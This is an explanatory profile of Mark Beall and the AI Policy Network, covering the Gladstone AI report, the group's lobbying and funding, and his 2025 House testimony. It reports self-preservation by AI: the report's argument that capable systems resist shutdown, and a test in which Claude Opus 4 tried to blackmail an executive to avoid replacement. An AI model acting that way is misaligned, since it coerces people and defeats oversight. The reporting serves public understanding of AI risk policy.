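# Mark Beall and the AI Policy Network

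## From the Pentagon's AI center to Gladstone AI, 2018 to 2024

Mark Beall is a former US Defense Department official who heads government affairs at the AI Policy Network (AIPN), a small Washington lobbying group that warns lawmakers about AI more capable than people. At the Pentagon, his job was to help the military adopt AI faster. He now tells members of Congress that the companies building the most capable AI systems could lose control of them.

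Beall's background matters because he has to persuade national security officials. In a review of a report Beall co-wrote, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that these officials mostly respond to specific, tangible scenarios, often with a foreign enemy in them. Losing control of AI involves neither, and someone who has worked among these officials has a better chance of a hearing on it than an academic does.

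Three terms recur in his work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Definitions of AGI vary, and Beall sometimes uses AGI and ASI interchangeably. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions.

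### The Joint AI Center

The Defense Department set up the Joint AI Center (JAIC) in 2018 and merged it into another office in 2022. *Bringing AI to the Joint Force*, an episode of the podcast The Convergence with three JAIC officials, describes the center's mission as speeding up "the delivery and adoption of AI". Staff were to work on large problems shared by several of the armed services, then give the services access to the resulting data sets and tools. Lieutenant General John Shanahan was the center's director when he testified at the 2019 U.S. Senate hearing *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense*.

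Beall ran the center's strategy and policy office, but sources give his title differently. Among biographies from his time there, ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall* has "Chief of Strategy and Policy", while BootstrapLabs' *Mark Beall* has "Chief of Strategic Engagement and Policy", as does an ExecutiveGov news item. Later biographies use grander titles. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall* calls him the first director of the center's Strategy and Policy Directorate, the Institute for Security and Technology calls him the center's "inaugural Director of AI Strategy and Policy", and the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr* calls him the "inaugural Pentagon AI Policy Director". These titles almost certainly all refer to the same job. The last could be misread to mean that he set AI policy for the whole department, when he headed one directorate of one center.

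The later biographies don't give dates for the job either. The center existed from 2018 to 2022, so Beall held the job sometime in those years, and he was already running a company by October 2022.

His office handled technical policy, communications, relations with allies and other agencies, and AI talent, according to ACT-IAC. Thunderbird School of Global Management also credits him with leading the design of the department's AI education strategy. Biographies like these usually come from their subjects, so they are decent evidence of his responsibilities but weak evidence of his achievements. Brookings credits Brendan McCord with founding the center and helping write the department's AI strategy, so Beall does not appear to have been the center's founder.

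Trade reporters covered a few of his public remarks. At a conference on AI in government, he said that AI was not a core strength of the department, so it had to look to industry to learn how to use it responsibly. He also said the Pentagon had to start treating data as a strategic asset. Edwards (2024) reports in *Mark Beall* that he urged the department to keep allies in mind as it builds military AI. The item's date must be wrong by some years, since it describes him as still at the center. These are ordinary remarks for an official trying to get a large organization to adopt a technology, and none of them mention machines escaping control.

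Before joining the center, Beall was a special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, working on great power competition and emerging technology. He had also held posts in the Pentagon's policy office on the Middle East, South Asia and counterterrorism. After leaving the center, he led Amazon Web Services' cloud program for the defense industry, according to *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a fundraising page by Starr, AIPN's chief operating officer.

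### How Gladstone AI won its commission

Gladstone AI was a four-person company that briefed government employees on AI. Its technical founders were the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had started an AI company in 2016 that another firm later acquired. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris dates the idea for Gladstone to OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020. The brothers concluded that the principle behind GPT-3 would extend well beyond that model and that the US government needed to hear about it.

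Most accounts call Beall a co-founder, including TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, which broke the news of the company's report. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* lists only the brothers as founders. Nobody disputes that he was chief executive for a time.

The Harrises told TIME that officials in their early briefings tended to agree the risks were serious but say another department was responsible. In late 2021 they found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the bureau. In October 2022 it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract in November,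 the month ChatGPT came out.

Jeremie Harris later described the firm as "a neutral source of expert technical analysis" with no outside funding. The point about funding is fair, but "neutral" is harder to accept, because the firm had spent a year telling officials that the danger was real before the bureau paid it to assess that danger.

### What the action plan proposed

Gladstone delivered the report in February 2024 and published it in March. The title page of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024) lists Edouard Harris as lead and corresponding author and Beall as third of three. Beall's biographies describe him as a co-author, which is accurate, but the title page doesn't show which parts were his. The same three had written a survey of AI technologies for the project in 2023.

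The work took thirteen months. The team spoke with more than two hundred people in the US, British and Canadian governments, at cloud companies, at AI safety organizations and at the frontier labs, which build the most capable general-purpose models. According to Egan's CNN story *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, these people included top AI executives and specialists in weapons of mass destruction.

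The report divides catastrophic risks into weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization means using AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to run swarms of robots. The report attributes loss of control to a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend. The standard argument goes roughly like this. Developers train a system toward a goal without being able to specify exactly what they want or check exactly what the system has learned. Whatever the goal is, having more resources and staying switched on will usually help the system reach it. So a capable enough system will tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown unless someone finds a way to prevent it. The report says that advanced systems built with current techniques might prove uncontrollable. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans in "all economic and strategically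 relevant domains", which is closer to what most people would call superintelligence.

On this view, competition makes both risks worse because a lab that expects the winner to take most of the profit has a strong incentive to put speed before security.

They proposed acting in stages. For the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an AI Observatory to follow the field, impose interim safety rules on developers and tighten controls on advanced chips. At the same time, the government would train officials, write contingency plans and pay for alignment research. From about the fourth year, a law would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to make rules and grant licenses, backed by civil and criminal liability. Finally, the United States would seek a treaty and an International AI Agency to verify that countries complied with it.

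The most contested part was the licensing, which depended on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) lists the example tiers, with Tier 2 starting at 10²³ operations, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. A Tier 2 model would also move up to Tier 3 if it scored 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The report described a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, as an irreversible event that could threaten national security. It described Tier 4 models as too dangerous to develop for the time being. GPT-4, already a year old, had taken an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which put it in Tier 4.

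The tiers were based on the "AI breakout timeline", the time someone starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the best in existence. The paper's example regime aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent, on worst-case assumptions. This was a strict limit. By a rough calculation, training GPT-4 in 18 months requires about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which some 450 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform at their full rated speed, or a little over a thousand at 40% efficiency. Meta alone was expected to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

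According to TIME, the report also said the government should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. It said the government could make chip exports conditional on hardware that reveals whether the chips are running a large training job. It also said the new agency might look at blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but conceded that this could harm American industry and might not be workable.

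### Objections and replies

Greg Allen, who directed an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a threshold without some outside shock. US policy at the time used thresholds differently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a threshold can trigger reporting and evaluation, which is how President Biden's executive order on AI used it. Allen had some sympathy for the worry about open weights, but asked whether a US ban would send open-source developers to Europe. Edouard Harris answered that the team had spent a lot of time looking for a way around the recommendation. They settled on it because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply strip out its safeguards, and because nobody can take back a release.

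Mowshowitz shared the fears behind the report and liked the structure of its plan, but he objected to its thresholds. He argued that applying them as written would gravely harm American competitiveness and mean going backwards, since models in the banned tier were already in public use. He would have set the threshold for an outright ban no lower than 10²⁷ operations and expected 10²⁸ to be more realistic. He also asked why China would sign a treaty designed to keep the supply of advanced chips in the hands of the United States and its allies, and found no answer in the report.

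Edouard Harris replied that every threshold was an example, meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent limits, and that the report said so in several places. That is true, and the executive summary also says that regulators should set their own numbers. But Mowshowitz answered that people will treat a published number as a proposal, so writers should choose examples they would be willing to adopt, and that seems right too.

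Other critics questioned the evidence. The report quoted a few alarmed lab employees out of some two hundred people consulted, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of the rest agreed. Some lab contacts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe during 2024 at between 4% and 20%, but he thought the question was worded so loosely that a swung election might count. No catastrophe occurred that year, which is only weak evidence against even the 20% estimate. Mowshowitz concluded that the report would do nothing to persuade an informed skeptic, and that is hard to dispute as far as the interview evidence goes.

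VentureBeat reported a weaker criticism, that Edouard Harris had once called the "paperclip maximizer" a deep and interesting question. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and Harris made the remark in a technical discussion of how such a system would first accumulate options and then use them up. The data scientist David Bader was more favorable. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), he saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, and he thought the plan was a good one.

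### What the government did with it

Very little came of the report, at least in public. Its first page states that its views are not those of the State Department, and the department did not answer TIME's questions, including whether the bureau had added AI to its list. Congress did not create the licensing agency. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July the administration's AI plan supported open-weight models, as CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* records, which was nearly the opposite of what Gladstone had asked for.

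Much of the detail is also out of date. The example regime treated GPT-4 as the frontier and assumed that governments could still keep models of that class out of general circulation, but Meta published the weights of one, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. Models small enough to run on a laptop now pass the 70% MMLU mark that was meant to flag a national security risk. The paper did anticipate part of this. It warned that better algorithms would let developers do more with less compute, and that limits based on compute might eventually stop working.

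In 2025, Edouard Harris recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI", in his report, which was mostly written in 2023. Two years later, he said, whole government offices took AGI seriously. He gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, rather than to his own report.

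### The super PAC

Beall had left Gladstone by the time the report came out. The day it was published, he launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). His co-founder was Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant with roots in the early Tea Party movement. Jeremie Harris said Gladstone had no part in the timing.

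The group wanted to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and wanted Congress to pass an AI safety law by the end of that year. Beall told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, it was the first super PAC of its kind. He said it had "secured initial investments", without naming any donors, and would raise millions of dollars for a national voter education campaign.

There is no known campaign spending, advertising or endorsement by the group. It may still have been active, but a committee that spent millions on a national campaign would have been hard to miss, and Congress passed no such law in 2024. A different group later raised money on that scale. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a nonprofit that has ties to three PACs, one backing Republicans, one backing Democrats and one backing both, and that received $20 million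 from the AI company Anthropic.

Steinhauser went on to run the Alliance for Secure AI, a public education nonprofit that launched in June 2025, according to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*. Beall advised the American Security Fund, which a lobbying filing with the U.S. Senate describes as a nonprofit advocating for AI safety and biosecurity. He then joined AIPN, which lobbied members of Congress directly.

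## How the AI Policy Network is run, funded and lobbies

Daniel Colson founded AIPN and is its executive director. He previously co-founded Reserve, a financial technology company. He also founded and runs the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that polls the public about AI and briefs lawmakers and journalists. AIPI's website lists him as the founder of both organizations but doesn't give a founding date for AIPN.

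That rules out Beall as the founder, but he may have helped launch the network in a looser sense. AIPN did not register to lobby Congress until April 2025, and Beall directs its dealings with Congress and the executive branch, so he could fairly claim to have helped start its lobbying. It is unclear whether he helped set up the organization itself.

### Who holds which post

In his 2025 fundraising appeal for AIPN, Starr listed a team of five. Colson led it, and Beall was president of government affairs. Starr ran operations and fundraising after a career in software and consulting. Daniel Eth oversaw the educational materials. He also researches whether automated AI research and development, in which AI systems design and train their successors, could set off a runaway acceleration in AI progress. Thomas Larsen guided policy and legislative strategy. He was also a researcher at the AI Futures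 Project, where he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

Some of this has changed. In a 2026 appeal, the AI Policy Institute lists Colson, Beall, Eth and Starr among its own staff, with Eth as director of strategy. Its head of policy is Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Larsen isn't on the list, but the appeal covers only the institute, so he may still work for the network.

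Beall appears there simply as "President", in charge of strategy and external affairs. This is probably a second job at a separate organization rather than a promotion, since Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report from April 2026, still describes him as AIPN's president of government affairs.

There are two organizations because of tax law. AIPN is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without a set limit but can't offer donors a tax deduction. AIPI is a 501(c)(3), which can offer the deduction but can do only limited lobbying. Roughly, telling a senator that people might lose control of AI counts as education, while asking the senator to vote for a particular bill counts as lobbying. The same person can do both, as long as the organizations keep their staff time and money separate.

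The overlap makes it hard to say which organization achieved what. AIPI's appeal lists Beall's June 2025 testimony to Congress among the institute's successes, but AIPN's 2025 appeal presents him as the network's link to Congress. Starr also writes that AIPI supports AIPN's efforts.

### The polls

AIPI hires polling firms to survey voters and takes the results to senior policymakers in both parties. According to its 2026 appeal, majorities across party lines support AI safety regulation and believe AI could cause catastrophic harm. The appeal doesn't include percentages, sample sizes or question wordings.

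The wording matters a lot here because an advocate's pollster chooses the questions and most voters haven't thought much about AI policy. Someone who agrees that the government should require safety tests might answer differently if the question mentioned higher costs or falling behind China. The pollster also decides which results to publicize. Hiring a reputable firm helps with the sample but doesn't address either problem.

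This is a good reason to discount AIPI's polls somewhat, but not to ignore them. Other pollsters have also found wariness about the industry. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their area, according to an article republished by Mehlman Consulting, though people can object to a local data center without worrying about superintelligence. Broad public support for some regulation is probably real, but that doesn't establish that voters want the particular bills AIPN lobbies on, or would choose a candidate because of them.

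### The budget

Starr said AIPN needed $1.17 million for 2025. It had received $629,000 over the previous twelve months and had pledges of another $125,000, all from individuals, which left a gap of about $412,000. Starr asked for $100,000 of that through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, and Jesse Richardson gave the full amount.

About 65% of the money was to pay for core staff, 20% for outside lobbying firms, and 15% for legal work, travel, offices and other overheads. If that split held for the whole year's budget, the amounts would be roughly $760,000, $235,000 and $175,000. The first two would cover a handful of salaries and a couple of modest lobbying contracts.

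The institute has since become the larger of the two, at least by its reported spending and budget. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and budgeted $3.87 million for 2026. It reported about $2.3 million in funding over twelve months and named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker focused on long-term risks to humanity, as its main source. It itemized two grants, of $1.435 million and $200,000, which total $1.635 million. The rest may have come from individuals or from a grant missing from the list. AIPI had about $1.8 million when it wrote the appeal, less than half its 2026 budget.

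### Lobbying money, compared with the companies'

Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, put AIPN's lobbying spending at $349,000 for the first nine months of 2025. It added the $264,000 AIPN reported to the $85,000 reported by Skyline Capitol, a firm AIPN had hired. This may count some money twice, since organizations are supposed to include payments to outside firms in their own figures, so the true total is between $264,000 and $349,000. According to Congress.wiki, Skyline's reported fees later reached $130,000, which implies another $45,000 in the last quarter of the year.

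The large AI companies spend far more. The table's 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and its 2026 figures come from Axios' *AI+ Government*, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* and an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

| Organization | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPN | January to September 2025 | $264,000 to $349,000 | Legis1 |
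| OpenAI | All of 2025 | Nearly $3 million | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| Nvidia | All of 2025 | $4.9 million | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| Meta | January to March 2026 | $7.1 million | Axios |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $3.53 million | Common Dreams |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | Common Dreams |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | POGO |

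POGO's figures imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $4.7 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, nearly 40 times the $124,000 that AIPN reported for the same quarter. Total spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026).

These totals overstate the money spent opposing AIPN. Companies also lobby on other issues, such as government contracts and energy, and POGO notes that some of them favor more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who co-founded the 2024 super PAC with Beall, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for AI safeguards.

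### Dinners, briefings and hired lobbyists

With so little money, AIPN concentrates on a small number of powerful people. Starr wrote in 2025 that over the past year it had held more than two dozen private events with key members of Congress, about half with each party. The events lasted one to three hours, and most were dinners. Unlike a hearing, where a member typically gets five minutes in front of an audience, a long private dinner lets members ask basic questions without looking foolish and gives the hosts time to explain an unfamiliar argument.

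Beall also briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence. Starr says the briefing was well received, citing the fact that Representative Ted Lieu, the caucus's vice chair, reposted Beall's tweet about it. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Lieu called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023 but was unconvinced a year later that Congress needed to crack down on it. The repost is fairly weak evidence because it doesn't show that he had changed his mind again.

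Outside firms provide much of AIPN's access to policymakers. Skyline Capitol signed up to lobby for AIPN in April 2025. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists three lobbyists: Chris Stewart, a Republican congressman until 2023, and two of his former aides. AIPN also hired the Vogel Group to advise on strategy, arrange meetings and help manage its lobbying. The firm employs Shaun Taylor, who previously handled defense legislation for a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee.

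AIPN's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists seven lobbyists. Six are Stewart, his two former aides, Taylor and two former Democratic aides. The seventh, who was not in the first-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), is a former congressman listed as Anderson Ferguson. He is almost certainly Drew Ferguson, a Georgia Republican who joined the law firm Alston & Bird after leaving Congress, according to *Lobbying World*. Former House members can't lobby Congress for a year after they leave, and Ferguson's year ended in January 2026.

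Beall isn't on the list, which is surprising because he directs the network's work with Congress. The law requires listing only people who make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for the client on lobbying. Testimony doesn't count as a lobbying contact. Beall may fall below the threshold, but the form doesn't show whether he does.

The Vogel Group, which works for AIPN, also represents Nvidia, according to the article Mehlman Consulting republished. Nvidia has more to lose than almost anyone from tighter export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. AIPN lists Taylor as a lobbyist on export control bills. Lobbying firms often serve clients with opposing interests, and nothing suggests that Vogel has mishandled this conflict, but AIPN's donors might want to know how the firm keeps the two accounts separate.

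A related organization may now be lobbying too. Chartwell Strategy Group, another Washington firm, has represented AI Policy Network Action since August 2026, and that client's name and stated purpose suggest it is a sister group.

### What AIPN lobbies on

When Skyline registered in April 2025, it listed only one subject, awareness of AI's opportunities and risks, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". The form AIPN signed in July 2026 repeats that phrase and adds eighteen bills, the annual defense bills and several spending measures.

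The largest group of bills concerns chips. Eight of the nine bills listed under trade deal with export controls, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Others would strengthen the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, or reward people who report chip smuggling. The ninth, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, is about AI's effect on employment, an odd fit for an organization that contrasts its focus with "current harms" in its appeal.

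AIPN's science agenda includes several bills on testing. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems, and the VET AI Act would set guidelines for outside audits. It also includes bills to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to create a system for reporting AI incidents. On the budget, AIPN wants money for research on aligning and controlling AI, and a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. Its defense agenda covers the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act and monitoring of foreign work on AGI.

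Lobbyists don't have to disclose whether they support a bill or how much time they spend on it, so the list is only a rough guide to AIPN's priorities. AIPN presumably supports most of these bills. Its 2025 filings also covered antitrust and liability for AI developers, according to Legis1, but neither topic appears in the first two filings of 2026.

Members of Congress can support most of this agenda without believing that superintelligence is near. They can back chip controls because they worry about China, or whistleblower protection because they distrust large companies. That makes it easier to build support for the bills, and Beall seems to adjust his pitch accordingly. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, a Republican member asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". According to the news report on Min's site, Beall warned that the country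 could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security.

### How much influence it has

In its 2026 appeal, AIPI says that very few people in Congress were discussing AGI or loss of control at the start of 2025, and that more than 30 members have since engaged with these subjects publicly without dismissing them. It says it deserves "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift".

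The shift is plausible, but it is very hard to check who deserves credit for it. AI improved a great deal over the same period, which alone would have drawn attention. At the April roundtable, many members brought up Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They might have done so even if nobody had lobbied them. An organization asking for money also has an incentive to overstate its role. Dozens of long private meetings probably changed how some members think, but nobody outside those meetings can say how many members they influenced.

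### The criticism of donor-funded groups

Critics of AI safety lobbying worry that a few rich donors are steering Washington toward speculative dangers. The best-known account, the 2023 Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, described how Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had paid for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that focusing on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. She also thought licensing AI developers would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial ties to Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy.

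A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. He denied that money motivated the group or its grantees. RAND, a think tank that had received Open Philanthropy grants, said analysts could study catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. That is true, but Congress has less attention to give. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that lawmakers would act on AI once and then move on.

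Conservatives have a different complaint. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported a claim by the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, that AI safety donors hire Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". The article was mainly about another organization, Humans First, whose leader denied taking Moskovitz's money.

Some of this applies to AIPN. Five of the seven lobbyists on its mid-2026 form came from Republican politics, but Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress at the time, and almost any lobbying group would have hired the same way. AIPN also works as a registered lobbyist, which is more open than paying for staff inside congressional offices. Raji's complaint about priorities is harder to answer, because AIPN advertises its focus on loss of control. Her worry about licensing applies less, because AIPN's filing names no licensing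 agency like the one Gladstone proposed, although the AI Risk Evaluation Act is a partial step toward one.

Neither appeal mentions Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, AIPI's largest known source of money, has a similar profile. Its main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about AI causing human extinction and who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. This gives the fund a financial link to a leading AI company, much like the links Politico described. The link doesn't show that Tallinn's investment affects what AIPI says, and chip controls or mandatory testing could easily cost Anthropic money. Whether AIPN's donors have similar links is unknown, because a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors and AIPN's appeal identifies only Richardson.

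## What Beall told a policy conference and Congress in mid-2025

In mid-2025 Beall made the same basic argument to two audiences in Washington. On May 31 he spoke at a conference run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The conference drew more than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers, according to the press release *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025). On June 25 he testified for AIPN before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

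The committee titled its hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), says the hearing would examine how America can "outpace authoritarian regimes". The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened by calling AI a strategic technology at the center of a new Cold War. He also promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to verify their location. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of a rogue AI army and said nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until "we know it is safe".

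Thomas Mahnken and Jack Clark also testified. Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. Clark co-founded Anthropic and was its head of policy. He expected "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, by late 2026 or early 2027.

### The two races

Beall argued that talk of an "AI race with China" combines two different races. One is a contest with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he described as great power politics "played with new pieces". The other is the race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time".

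In his written statement, Beall (2025) concluded that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". His argument is roughly that in an ordinary contest, the country that gets a technology first benefits from it, but with superintelligence, people may lose control of the system. A country that builds it under today's conditions would therefore endanger itself along with everyone else, even if it got there before China.

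His examples of harm make his argument less clear. He warned that such systems, in the wrong hands and without guardrails, could destroy electric grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world. A hostile government could do most of that with an AI that obeyed it. If that were the only danger, beating China would be a sensible response, because winning is pointless only if the winner loses control of its AI.

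Some members heard only the case for winning the race. In the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, credited Beall with saying that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win." But Beall had said that a crisis could follow if any nation, particularly a hostile one, built superintelligence. He answered Johnson's question about data centers without correcting the summary. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, later said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century.

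Beall's evidence was mostly that eminent people are worried. He cited Nobel laureates, winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and architects of AI who were "purchasing remote bunkers". The bunkers are weak evidence because Beall didn't name any buyers. Krishnamoorthi had cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, but that doesn't show that several people were buying them.

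Clark offered better evidence, from a test in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said that models from every major lab behave similarly in tests, but that this was an extreme experiment and nobody had seen the behavior in the real world. The blackmail falls far short of a superintelligence escaping control, but it is the kind of resistance to replacement that Beall's argument predicts.

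### Protect, promote and prepare

Beall organized his proposals under three verbs. One of them, "protect", meant stopping China's military from buying, stealing or downloading American technology, mainly through tighter control of chips.

"Promote" meant deregulation and faster adoption. Beall wanted to remove the bureaucracy that keeps AI from soldiers and intelligence officers, and to supply allies with American AI technology before they had to choose a Chinese alternative. He said that AI and other digital tools could make the US military "twice as lethal at half the cost", but gave no basis for the figures.

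"Prepare" dealt with superintelligence. Beall urged Congress to set up a classified program to test AI systems for two risks, loss of control and weaponization, so that members would have data before they had to make decisions. He didn't say which agency would run it, whether companies would have to hand over their models, or what would happen if a model did badly. Clark also wanted more federal testing, and he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office to do it.

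Beall's other proposal was that the United States consider a "narrow dialogue" with China about reducing the risks if very powerful and uncontrollable AI appeared imminent. Any understanding would depend on verification. Working out how two rivals can inspect each other's AI projects could easily take years, so if they wait until uncontrollable systems are imminent, they will probably have started too late.

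### The figure for smuggled chips

To show how badly controls were working, Beall told the committee that smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. He credited the estimate to the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The source is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), which the center had published two weeks earlier.

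The number of chips is a fair but slightly low summary of Grunewald and Fist's estimate. They thought the total more likely than not exceeded 100,000, and their median estimate was about 140,000. But their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and they warned against treating the estimate as a count of confirmed cases.

They built most of the estimate by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one moved. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Values near the middle of those ranges, such as 75 sellers and 130 chips, give about 117,000 chips a year. The result depends heavily on the monthly volume, whose high end is almost 60 times its low end. They also allowed for a smaller chance that Asian cloud companies were acting as fronts and diverting chips in bulk.

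Beall's $2 billion doesn't match the "several billion dollars" that Grunewald and Fist wrote. A profit calculation in their notes implies about $30,000 a chip, or $3 billion for 100,000. One smuggled order they cite, 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips for $120 million, works out at $50,000 each. Beall's figure was therefore probably too low, and the mistake weakened his case.

A bigger problem is that Beall left out the uncertainty later in the hearing. When Moolenaar asked about smuggling, Beall stated as fact that more than 100,000 chips "made their way to China". Later evidence does suggest the scale was about right. Epoch AI, a research group, added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Most of those allegations remain unproven in court, and Epoch calls its total "neither a ceiling nor a floor".

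### What members asked him

Congress was then debating a moratorium on state AI laws, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked what would happen without one. Beall called it a tough question. He said thousands of state bills would slow American companies down, but polls showed that the public wanted federal guardrails. He didn't say whose polls, though AIPI, which is run by AIPN's founder, publishes some. Ideally, he said, Congress would pass guardrails together with federal preemption, which would override state laws. He argued that a lax approach to nuclear energy had potentially led to an accident and then to crippling regulation, so modest rules for AI now could prevent an overreaction later.

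That leaves out the harder case, in which Congress overrides the states without setting rules of its own. Clark, who also preferred a federal framework, did address this case, saying that without such a framework the country should "retain optionality" to act at the state level.

Johnson asked about the risks of putting data centers abroad. Beall thought that building some overseas was probably right in the near term, because the United States was short of energy, but that the country should expand at home as well. The next answer was that the risk depends on whether an American cloud company or the host country controls the chips. The transcript prints this answer under Johnson's name, but the speaker is almost certainly Beall, since Johnson asks the questions before and after it and it opens with "Yes, sir". Nimitz Tech's summary of the hearing, *Hearing 6-25-25 Algorithms and Authoritarians*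 (2025), also credits Beall with the response on data centers.

Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked about espionage and leaks of AI models. Beall named two urgent problems. The first was that Chinese users could legally rent restricted chips through cloud services, and he recommended the Remote Access Security Act to stop them. The second was the publication of model weights. If an American company publishes a powerful model, Chinese developers can download it and run it on the chips they already have, which weakens the chip controls. Beall asked how capable a model must be before publishing it is unacceptable but didn't suggest an answer, though the Gladstone report he co-wrote in 2024 had offered example thresholds.

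Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement on AI like the Geneva Conventions. Beall said the United States had to decide what it wanted on three subjects. The first was the military balance, which AI could upset by inventing new missiles or missile defenses. The second was autonomous weapons, which could spread around the world without rules like those the Pentagon adopted in 2012. The third was superintelligence, which he said might be to people as people are to snails. Moulton's time ran out before Beall could say what an agreement should contain.

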